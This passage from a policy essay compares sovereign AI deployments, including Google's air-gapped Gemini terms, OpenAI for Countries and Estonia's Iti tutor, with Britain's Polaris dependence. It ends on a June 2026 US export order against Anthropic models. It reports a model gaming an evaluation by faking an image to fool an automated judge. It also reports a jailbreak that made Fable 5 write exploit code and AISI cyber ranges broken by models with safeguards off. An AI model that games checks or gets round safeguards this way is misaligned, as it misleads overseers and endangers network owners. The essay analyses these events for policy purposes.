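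Several of these clauses have less effect on Gemini than they appear to, or a different one. The 30-day rule applies only to customers who run the platform themselves. Gemini comes only with Google as the operator, so Google's staff would install new releases for a ministry that uses it. For customers who do run the platform themselves, the rule reverses the 1963 position. Britain could decide what to order and when, whereas these customers must accept each release on Google's timetable, and Google disclaims liability for any harm that results if they don't.

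The year's notice covers "Software", and Google specifies that customers use Gemini "as a Service and not as Software". On a plain reading, then, the notice and the one-year warranty cover the surrounding platform but not the frontier model, which is the part a government would find hardest to replace. A separately negotiated contract could extend both to the model.

The terms on fine-tuning matter most for any division of labour like that between Britain and the United States. If a government fine-tunes a Google model on its own legal or military records, neither Google nor anyone else may use the result without the government's permission, even after the contract ends. This protects national secrets. But Google's definition of "Google Models" includes these fine-tuned versions, and the customer must delete all Google Models on termination, so nobody may use the national version after that.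 Britain would be in a similar position if it had to dismantle its warheads when the missile contract expired.

A government can keep somewhat more if it builds an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on its own data and attached to a larger model. Google claims no ownership of such adapters as long as they contain none of its existing intellectual property. The government could therefore keep its adapter after a break with Google, but would have no model to attach it to, since an adapter trained for one model does not generally work on another. The training data is probably the government's most durable contribution, because the government could use it again with a different supplier.

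The customer must also follow Google's prohibited-use policy, including any later changes. Customers may not use the generative services for clinical purposes, so a health ministry could use Gemini to schedule appointments but not to help diagnose patients. Some services let the customer alter or switch off the safety filters, but the customer then takes sole responsibility for the outputs. A recipient state could therefore have its own safety layer only as far as Google allowed. The Polaris treaty, by contrast, restricted who could handle the missiles but contained no list of approved targets.

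### Suspending a system that nobody can switch off remotely

In *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*, Tarre (2026) reports that Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version of Gemini. This is believable, because a computer with no outside connection cannot receive a command to stop. The air-gapped version also does not need to contact Google every half hour, as the connected version does.

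Google Cloud nevertheless reserves the right to suspend or terminate a customer's use immediately in several situations, including a breach of the security rules for staff and equipment. It can also do so if it suspects the customer of developing a competing product, reverse-engineering a model, or offering the generative services to people under 18, and it would not have to prove its suspicion in court first.

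Both positions can be true, because Google could stop the service without a remote switch. It could tell the customer to stop, as any licensor can. Google supplies Gemini only where it runs the system, so it could also instruct its own operators to stop. The lack of a remote switch protects a government against a sudden command from California, but much less against an instruction to the people who run the machines. British officers carry out every step of a Trident launch, so no American supplier could stop one by instructing its own staff.

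A government determined to keep using Gemini would still have advantages that a user of hosted access lacks. The computers would be behind its own guards. If it had insisted on local operators, it might persuade some of them to work for it instead. Google could sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to recover its weights from a defence site against the government's wishes. The government could also ask its legislature to authorise continued use in an emergency.

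The difficulty would be keeping the system working. Its new operators would get no more fixes from Google and might lack some of its engineers' knowledge. Even routine upkeep could cause trouble. One of the 17 hotfixes changed how the platform handles its lists of revoked security certificates, which expire after a set period and have to be renewed. If the installation worked like Cirrascale's machine, a power failure could erase the model and leave no copy to reload. Public estimates of how long Trident would last without American help depend largely on servicing and spares, while the equivalent estimate for an air-gapped Gemini would depend on how well the government's own staff understood the system when Google left. A government could improve that understanding in advance by placing its engineers alongside Google's.

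A government could also prepare to change suppliers. On 2 December 2026 the UK government announced a £3.1 million contract with the British firm Arondite for Sovereign Harness, a project meant to let defence users swap AI models from different companies without changing the systems around them, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026). This is cheap by defence standards, and Britain has never had a similar option with Trident because no other country sells a missile that fits its submarines. Switching works only if an acceptable second model is available inside the same secure network.

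Under American export law, the US government could start a dispute even if Google and its customer were on good terms. An order against exports, like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, could stop Google from sending new versions and repairs, and perhaps from letting its staff assist a foreign government. A team recruited in Britain would still be working for a company under American jurisdiction. The order could not erase what was already installed in a disconnected data centre, but Google would have strong reasons to comply, and its terms require each party to obey applicable laws. The terms also let Google end maintenance of a software version early if it reasonably needs to do so to comply with the law.

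Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that buyers of these sovereign products remain exposed to commercial contracts and US export controls. They point out that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. That promise implies that such an order is conceivable, and it does not commit the companies to keep supplying the services.

In 1963 the promise to supply Britain came from the American government, which also controlled exports. Stopping deliveries today would break a treaty. The American government is not a party to Google's contract with a foreign ministry and has promised that ministry nothing. Google cannot solve this by offering better terms, because it cannot bind its own government. A state that wanted assurance as firm as Britain's would need an agreement with the United States as well as with Google.

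### The ban on building similar models

Google prohibits customers from using the service or its outputs to develop a similar or competing product, replace a Google model, or create or improve models like it. The Polaris Sales Agreement has no equivalent condition. If a state had to accept such a condition to obtain Gemini, it might look like a promise to stay out of frontier AI in return for supply.

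The condition limits only what a customer may do with Google's service, and leaves the customer free to train a rival model by other means. A government could run Gemini while a separate team built a national model, provided that team used neither Gemini nor its output. The treaty contained a similar but milder restriction. Britain could not use American documents to set up its own Polaris production line, but it remained free to design a different missile.

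The ban could still slow a national programme down. Google's terms rule out distillation, a common short cut in which engineers train a new model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. The terms would also make it risky for the national team to use Gemini for everyday work such as writing code, since that is arguably using the service to develop a competing product. Keeping the national team separate from the team working with Gemini would be a nuisance in a large country and could be a serious obstacle in a small one, where both might need the same few engineers.

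The ban would do very little to prevent an AI race. Google wrote it to protect its business, and Google alone decides whether to enforce it. It applies to the customer, which may be a single ministry, and the main penalty is the loss of Gemini. A promise of abstention would matter most for a state close to having a comparable model of its own, and that state would care least about losing Gemini.

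## How far a frozen model falls behind in a year

A state with a model on its own premises could keep running it after supply stopped, but the model would lose value as better ones appeared. The results of 2026 make it possible to estimate how quickly.

### A model frozen in December 2025

Suppose a state takes delivery of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and then receives no new versions. Even if it has the full weights, enough chips to run them and engineers who understand the system, it will still be running GPT-5.2 in December 2026.

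The Remote Labor Index is a useful test here because it consists of real paid work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself with software tools, gets the client's brief and files and must deliver a finished product. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

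The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the test's launch in October 2025. GPT-5.2 later got the same score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The next two results in the table come from the same source. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates the Fable 5 result to July and puts it slightly higher, at 16.1 per cent. The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

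| Model | Released | Score | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (the frozen model) | December 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of this improvement comes from better software around the models. For its 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The state could build similar software for GPT-5.2 and might then score above 2.5 per cent. But GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, scored only 6.3 per cent with this software, and GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have done better. Even at 6.3 per cent, the state would complete fewer than one-sixth as many projects as a rival with Fable 5.2.

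The gap opened through frequent releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5, which outsiders had tested by July, through GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

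### The same year in computer security

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete 80 per cent of the time. A task's length is AISI's estimate of how long it would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, 16 minutes would become about an hour and a half after a year.

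Progress was faster than that. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI first reported on in April 2026, succeeded every time on AISI's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had timed human experts on only a few of them. Sonnet 4.5 also may not have been the best model at hacking in late 2025. Still, models were clearly improving, since AISI's tasks had become too easy to measure the newest ones properly.

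AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has no planted weak path, unlike earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed every time. The even older GPT-5.2 would almost certainly have failed too.

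The attacks are also getting cheaper. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off both models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get this performance. A hostile intelligence service using its own model or a stolen one would not face those safeguards.

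The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, responded to the year's progress by warning that frontier models were changing the "risk calculus for all organisations" (Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an article by the British security firm fromIT, the agency considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The frozen model in this example is as old as such an analysis.

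### How Britain kept Polaris for 28 years

Polaris was on patrol with the Royal Navy from 1968 to 1996. Trident II began its patrols in December 1994 and should serve for 48 years, until about 2042. Britain was the only user of Polaris for its last 15 years, because the US Navy had ended its Polaris patrols in 1981.

Keeping Polaris was expensive for Britain. The US Navy began replacing the missile in 1971 with Poseidon, which carried more warheads and could aim them at separate targets. Britain worried that its Polaris warheads would no longer get through the missile defences around Moscow, so it developed Chevaline, which added decoys and hardened the warheads against nearby nuclear explosions. In January 1980 Francis Pym, the defence secretary, told Parliament that Chevaline would cost about £1 billion.

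Britain could have asked for Poseidon, the newer missile. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1973), in *U.K. Questions on Polaris*, sent Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, a draft reply to British questions about the choice. The American officials who prepared the draft considered Article IV of the Polaris Sales Agreement, which covered sharing later developments, sufficient authority to sell Poseidon if Britain wanted it. The first Poseidon production line would start to close in September 1973, and any later order would include the rising cost of restarting production.

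Britain therefore fell behind its supplier partly by choice, and could pay to avoid the worst consequences. Its engineers could add decoys to an old missile without getting a new one from America. The state with GPT-5.2 could likewise improve the software around its model or fine-tune it further. But judging by the Remote Labor Index, better software would close only a small part of the gap.

### Why a missile can age more slowly than a model

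A British missile has to get past Russian defences, but it does not need to be better than a Russian missile. Those defences take years to design and build, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited how many interceptors the Soviet Union and the United States could deploy.

The two allies disagreed in 1973 about how quickly those defences might improve. British officials suggested that the Soviet Union would need 12 years to develop an interceptor like Sprint, a very fast American missile designed to destroy warheads in the atmosphere. The Americans replied that Sprint had taken 12 years largely because of changing goals, long policy debates and tight budgets. They said simpler changes could defeat the British decoys "within a few years", such as an interceptor that waited until the atmosphere had separated the light decoys from the heavy warheads. Even the shorter American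 estimate was a few years, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months.

A model that defends a network competes directly with whatever the attackers are using. Leicht, a policy analyst who advises smaller powers to import frontier AI, argues that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts a security deficit. Attackers can create that deficit without the best model. In AISI's cyber tests, recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so criminals could probably have downloaded a model as capable as GPT-5.2 by the middle of 2026.

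Leicht extends the argument to commerce, where firms with inferior AI could lose business to foreign competitors. The closest existing example is high-frequency trading, in which companies spend heavily to save microseconds. Governments may also face a flood of AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings, which they could struggle to process with weaker tools. The argument is less certain for commerce than for security, because a company's success depends on more than its software. Leicht accepts that not every use will require the best model.

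Leicht also writes that a country cannot stockpile AI capability. This is slightly too strong for a state that holds the weights, because it has stored one model and can run as many copies as its chips allow. But it cannot stockpile next year's model, as Britain might stockpile spare parts, because that model does not yet exist.

### Work an old model can still do

A large share of government work involves no adversary. Officials translate letters, transcribe interviews, sort applications and search archives, and the standard they need hardly changes from year to year. GPT-5.2 would do these jobs as well in December 2026 as it did a year earlier. Its training data would not include laws passed after it was trained, but staff could supply the current text with each request.

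The newest model can also be a poor choice for such work. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It took more than four minutes to produce its first word, so an official with a caller on the line could not use it in this form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5. But both models date from the same autumn, so this comparison is only weak evidence that a year-old model would be good enough.

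The gap is large on the Remote Labor Index, but even there Fable 5.2 failed on more than half the projects. Both states would still have to hire a professional for those.

Another advantage of an old version is that its users know its faults. A benefits office would want to treat the same claim the same way in March and October, which is easier if the model has not changed. A model can change significantly even when its name stays the same. In AISI's tests, a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview solved a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before, including the earlier checkpoint. A state that accepted updates automatically could receive a model much more capable of hacking without having requested that capability.

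### Fine-tuning and testing again

A state that keeps receiving new models has to repeat its own work on each one. The national team can reuse its training data, but it must fine-tune each new model and check that the result still follows national law and handles the local language properly. It must also retest the safety layer, because a new model may refuse different requests or get past a filter in new ways.

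How often this happens depends on which updates the state accepts. Anthropic's practice suggests that the state should check even minor ones. The company reran its cyber tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and found that the two models were its strongest yet in that field.

Governments have published little about how long national fine-tuning takes, but outside tests give a rough idea of how long evaluation takes. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before its release. Anthropic was presumably doing other work on the model during those weeks, so they don't reflect testing time alone.

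Seven weeks is nevertheless a plausible time to allow for fine-tuning a model, testing it and fixing any problems found. A state that took that long to adapt each Fable release would have finished Fable 5 in late July, five weeks before Fable 5.1 appeared. It would have finished Fable 5.1 on 20 October, less than three weeks before Fable 5.2. Between 9 June and 9 November, its officials would have had the newest version on only 55 of 153 days. They would still have been far better equipped than officials using GPT-5.2.

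The tests also go out of date. Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, wrote that he had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tried them. A country that wanted its own tests of this difficulty would need some people to build new ones while others checked the latest model.

Automation can save some of this labour, but the Center for AI Safety found that its automated judge for the Remote Labor Index greatly overrated a newer model. The Center had adjusted the judge until its results for older models matched those of human evaluators, yet it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the human figure. On one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The automated judge did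 rank the models in roughly the right order, so a government could use it to choose which new model to examine first, but could not safely rely on it to decide whether that model was fit for use.

A state therefore has good reason to update different services at different speeds, unless its contract sets a deadline for installing new releases. The benefits office could keep one thoroughly tested version for a year or more. The team defending government networks would need new models within days or weeks and would have to accept briefer testing. It could limit the danger by first running each new model on a copy of the network, since a model with access to the real network could damage it.

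## National versions of ChatGPT on a model the supplier keeps

A state can keep up with new models most easily by leaving them on the supplier's computers and letting the supplier replace them. The state can still change how the model responds to its citizens. OpenAI offers governments such an arrangement, and students in upper secondary schools across Estonia have used a national version of ChatGPT since January 2026.

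### What OpenAI for Countries offers

OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its data-centre project with the American company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI would help each participating country build data centres on its own soil, which would support what the company calls the sovereignty of the country's data. Citizens would get a ChatGPT customised for their language and culture, for purposes such as health care, education and public services. OpenAI and local investors would also pay into a national fund for start-ups. The company hoped to begin with ten countries or regions.

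In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. Britain also contributed to American research costs when it bought Polaris, but it then held the missiles. OpenAI's partners would help pay for "continued US-led AI leadership", the same lead that makes them dependent.

OpenAI makes the offer "in coordination with the US government". Its announcement doesn't explain what this involves, but a security paper OpenAI published later that month mentions talks with the officials who oversee export controls. Washington therefore has a say in who gets the service, but has not promised to keep it running.

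### What Estonia changed

Estonia reached its agreement with OpenAI in February 2025, according to Fintech Baltic. A foundation called AI Leap runs the programme, and the state and private companies share the cost. Apolitical, a website for public servants, reports that between 64 and 90 per cent of the country's students already used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. Trials in Turkey and the Netherlands gave some reason to worry about this. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that some pupils came to depend on a language model and, when the researchers took it away, did worse than classmates who had never used one.

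AI Leap built an app called Iti to make students do more of the thinking. Iti is based on ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT for schools and universities, and was built with help from OpenAI and the University of Tartu. When a student requests an essay about the Greek gods, Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT just writes it. Iti keeps its answers brief and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. It can also recognise signs of distress and direct the student to Estonian support services. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, gives the example of an Estonian teenager in an emergency, who needs the number 112 and not the American 911.

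Most of this seems to have required no new training of the model. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes Visak's team refining the app's "system instructions", text that the model receives before the student's first message and the student normally does not see. OpenAI's newsletter *The Future Starts in This Room* likewise describes a version of ChatGPT with "prompts customized to Estonia teaching and culture". AI Leap also works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve how foreign models handle Estonian, which could involve fine-tuning. If it does, OpenAI would be altering weights that it keeps.

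Instructions are easy to write and to carry over to a new model, but a model may not follow them reliably. AI Leap therefore tests Iti continuously against 19 criteria written by Estonian educational psychologists. They cover whether the app helps students plan, prompts them to catch their own mistakes and asks them to explain their reasoning. When Iti falls short, the team adjusts it.

### Results from the first year

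The pilot covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Apolitical reports that by March 2026, 7,700 students had activated their accounts and just under half of those used the app each week. In May the education minister, Kristina Kallas, told Politico that roughly half of the 20,000 were using it. Also in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, a figure closer to the number of students eligible for an account than to the number who used one.

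Students who tried the app before its national release liked being asked questions, but the survey at the end of the first year was much less encouraging. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary that checks a report by OpenAI against AI Leap's own figures, gives an average rating of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 students. The app's net promoter score was −27.5, meaning that students who would advise others against it outnumbered its keen supporters by 27.5 percentage points. The sample is small, and students may dislike a tutor that withholds answers even if they learn more from it.

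Teachers were more positive about AI in general. Of 828 who answered a survey, 794 used it in their work, and those who estimated the time it saved them reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. But AI Leap had given teachers premium accounts for both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so these figures are poor evidence for the value of the national adaptation.

No one yet knows whether Iti improves learning. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and students' chat logs, with findings expected before the end of 2026. In its November report, OpenAI accepted that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction do not show that students are learning. It advised governments to commission independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. Estonia would do well to take that advice, since OpenAI is a partner in the Tartu trial.

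*Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that AI Leap extended to vocational and basic schools in September. Pupils in basic schools do not get Iti yet, and AI Leap is concentrating on training their teachers, although Visak says these pupils use AI on a massive scale.

### The limits OpenAI sets

A government that customises ChatGPT must work within OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) names the Estonian app as a pilot for localisation. A country may adapt the language and tone and build in its own curriculum and teaching methods, but it may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". A ministry could therefore have ChatGPT teach national history in the order of the national textbook, but could not have it deny a massacre that the textbook leaves out.

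OpenAI sets some limits on every use of its models, including any use under OpenAI for Countries. It says it will not let the models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction. It also rules out using them to manipulate or exclude people on a large scale, or to weaken their participation in civic life.

OpenAI accepts that national law may require ChatGPT to leave information out of an answer. ChatGPT must then tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. For example, if a country bans publishing the names of children in court cases, ChatGPT could withhold a name but would have to tell the user that it had done so because of the law. It must also tell the user what type of information a law has required it to add, and why.

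This rule may seldom matter in Estonia. It could matter a great deal in Kazakhstan or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which are also in OpenAI's education programme and restrict political speech far more. Censors usually prefer that readers not know what kind of material is missing, so the rule gives readers there some protection from their own government. But it also lets a foreign company decide how that government's laws appear on the screen.

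However, the promises about factual balance and disclosure cover products that OpenAI itself provides to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Governments can also build their own products on OpenAI's models through a programming interface. A ministry's chatbot built this way would still be subject to the ban on severe harms, but the post does not clearly require it to disclose omissions. It is unclear, for example, which rules cover Siraj, a Jordanian school assistant that OpenAI says more than a million students have used.

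OpenAI can also change the limits, which come from its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company says it refines this document continuously. In a risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned in 2026, researchers at the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics identified 12 risks, including "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside provider conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. If this happens, the state can complain or change its instructions to the model, but it cannot retrain the model.

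### Who holds the weights

OpenAI's security paper suggests that hosting a model in a national data centre does not put it under national control. The company will keep "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models, and no person or organisation will get access without its direct approval. The paper also promises protection built into the hardware and "strong cryptographic safeguards". It never mentions weights, so their exact location can only be inferred. But if OpenAI decides who can reach the model, a partner government does not have custody of it in any useful sense, even if the file is stored in its capital.

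If such a government seized the data centre, it would get chips, electricity and cooling, and probably a model file it could not read. It could still use the chips to run another model. In a dispute, the data centre may therefore be worth more to the country than the customised ChatGPT it was built to run.

A partner also cannot count on getting every new model. OpenAI will assess the risks before each deployment, and warns that some advanced models may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". This is a reasonable precaution for a company that fears theft, but it means a country could pay for a data centre and then learn that OpenAI considers the site unsafe for its best model, a risk Britain did not run with Polaris.

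Much about OpenAI's plans for Britain remained undecided after it launched Stargate UK in September 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company. Sackley (2025), in *Britain Doesn’t Need a $1 Trillion Company; It Needs a Trillion-dollar System*, argued at the time that Britain was getting only "delegated custody", because the model weights, update timing and safety governance would remain under American control. Sackley wrote that this was by explicit agreement but cited no document. OpenAI's security paper makes the claim plausible.

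By June 2026, The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* had listed Stargate UK among flagship American projects that had "stumbled", without saying what had gone wrong. In October, Microsoft pulled out of a plan to lease computing capacity from Nscale at Loughton, north-east of London, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reported. Microsoft would have been the main tenant there, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. Loughton was not part of Stargate UK, but its troubles suggest that Britain may find it hard to secure even the buildings and chips.

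OpenAI announced a much larger project, Stargate UAE, in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 was to build one gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi, and the partners aimed to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Even a finished site would leave OpenAI in control of the models if the company followed its own security paper.

Estonia's school programme uses a hosted service that OpenAI could end, although students' data stays within Europe. The programme doesn't depend on a national data centre.

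### Why the national part is a poor warhead

The United States could deliver Polaris missiles without the warhead, the most destructive part of the weapon. A country's fine-tuning and safeguards differ from a warhead first because a frontier model is already dangerous without them when it leaves the supplier. After testers switched its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network without any government having added to the model.

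National safeguards hold such abilities back, so they are more like a safety catch than an explosive. Fine-tuning can add something dangerous, for instance if a defence ministry trains a model on secret information about an enemy's computer networks. But most of the skill needed to use that information would still come from the supplier. This may be one reason OpenAI keeps hold of its models, whereas the United States was willing to load its missiles onto British submarines.

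The national part is also cheap. AI Leap's pilot year had a budget of €4 million, which had to cover teacher training and research as well as the app. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4, a model now long out of date, had cost more than $100 million. The low price is good for Estonian taxpayers, but it gives the country less to bargain with than Britain had in its warhead work. Estonia's main value to OpenAI is as a showcase, which OpenAI's newsletter calls a "lighthouse", and as a place to study learning on a national scale. That value will probably fall as more countries join OpenAI's education programme. By May 2026 it had eight partners, and Singapore was just joining.

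The system would also work without the national part. Without AI Leap's instructions, students would still have ordinary ChatGPT, which would write the essay about the Greek gods at once, and many of them might prefer it.

Estonia does have one advantage over Britain, which is that much of its work could survive a change of supplier.

| Part of the Estonian service | Where it is | After a break with OpenAI |
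|---|---|---|
| Questions before answers, and short replies | Instructions to the model | Estonia could adapt them, though another model might follow them less well |
| The 19 criteria for good tutoring | Tests of the app's answers | Estonia could test any other model against them |
| Privacy of students' chats | Estonian law | The law would still apply |
| Fluency, subject knowledge and reasoning | OpenAI's weights | Estonia would need another model |

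Estonia already has a second supplier, since its teachers use Gemini, and could presumably build a version of Iti on it if it had a dispute with OpenAI. A dispute with the US government would be harder to protect against, because Gemini is American too and the Tartu researchers warn that an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure.

### Data, rules and deployment

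A defender of national versions could accept all of this and still argue that a school system does not need to make the dangerous part. The decisions that matter to a school system are who can read students' conversations, what teachers may use AI for, and when the service starts, and Estonia made all three itself.

The clearest evidence is that Estonian law delayed the release of OpenAI's product to students. Schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until parliament amended the law in December 2025, so students got Iti several months after their teachers got accounts. Estonian law also treats a student's chats as private correspondence. Visak told GovInsider that teachers cannot read them without the student's explicit consent, even when a student has written something worrying. Estonia therefore decided how to balance privacy against protection. AI Leap also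 insisted that OpenAI not use the conversations to train its models.

Greece has relied even more on rules. According to Park's summary of OpenAI's report, two Greek ministries issued a joint decision in May 2026 on AI in secondary schools. The decision makes participation voluntary for schools and requires trained teachers to supervise. Schools must assess the effects on privacy before they start, and may not leave a student's assessment to a machine alone. Rules like these would be useful with any company's model.

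Some organisations can use a model only if it runs in a suitable location. The Next Web points out that a bank or defence contractor often cannot legally send its most sensitive records to an American data centre. This is part of the appeal of Cosine, a British start-up that plans a model customers can run on their own systems. Companies including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems have signed non-binding agreements to help design it. But Cosine's model is also meant to free customers from foreign suppliers, which a national version of ChatGPT does not do.

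The reply is persuasive for schools and other services where the main danger is misuse of citizens' data or a badly designed product, but less so where an interruption would do serious harm. The Tartu researchers' 12 risks include a failure of the underlying service and a price rise that the state budget could not easily absorb. A school that loses Iti can go back to textbooks for a month, but a ministry that had reorganised its work around a hosted model might no longer have enough staff to work without it.

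If a state cares about data and rules, the closest British equivalent is the prime minister's sole authority to order a launch. Estonia's parliament has comparable authority over who may use Iti and for what purposes. But a prime minister's order to fire needs no American help at the time. Estonia's parliament can forbid schools to use OpenAI's model, but it cannot keep the model running.

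## The American order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, including Americans. It was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The order lasted 18 days. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption without success.

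### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

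Mythos 5 runs with some of these restrictions lifted. Anthropic first offered it only to existing partners, such as the members of Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic planned to add more partners "in consultation with the US government", so the government already had some say over who received it.

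Because the two versions share their weights, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards gains some of what Mythos can do. Testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past them before the release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

### The order of 12 June

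Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company's claim of a jailbreak had alarmed the government. Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks.

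The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

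Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Many people also reach a model through other software. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that their foreign employees or contractors might be using Fable through a sales platform or coding tool that sent requests to it automatically. The order took effect immediately, leaving Anthropic no time to build a system for checking nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

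Lutnick did not describe the security problem in any detail. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relays a Reuters report that he was worried about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic said that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It later checked whether other models could produce the one exploit obtained with the Amazon technique. All the models it tested could, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

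The British law firm Mishcon de Reya found this defence awkward because Anthropic had spent months describing its Mythos models as exceptionally dangerous (*Who pulls the plug*, 2026). Both claims can be true if the Amazon technique unlocked only ordinary abilities. But Anthropic tested only that technique, and could not rule out a better one that would give a foreign intelligence service the rest of Mythos's abilities.

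### Britain's request for an exemption

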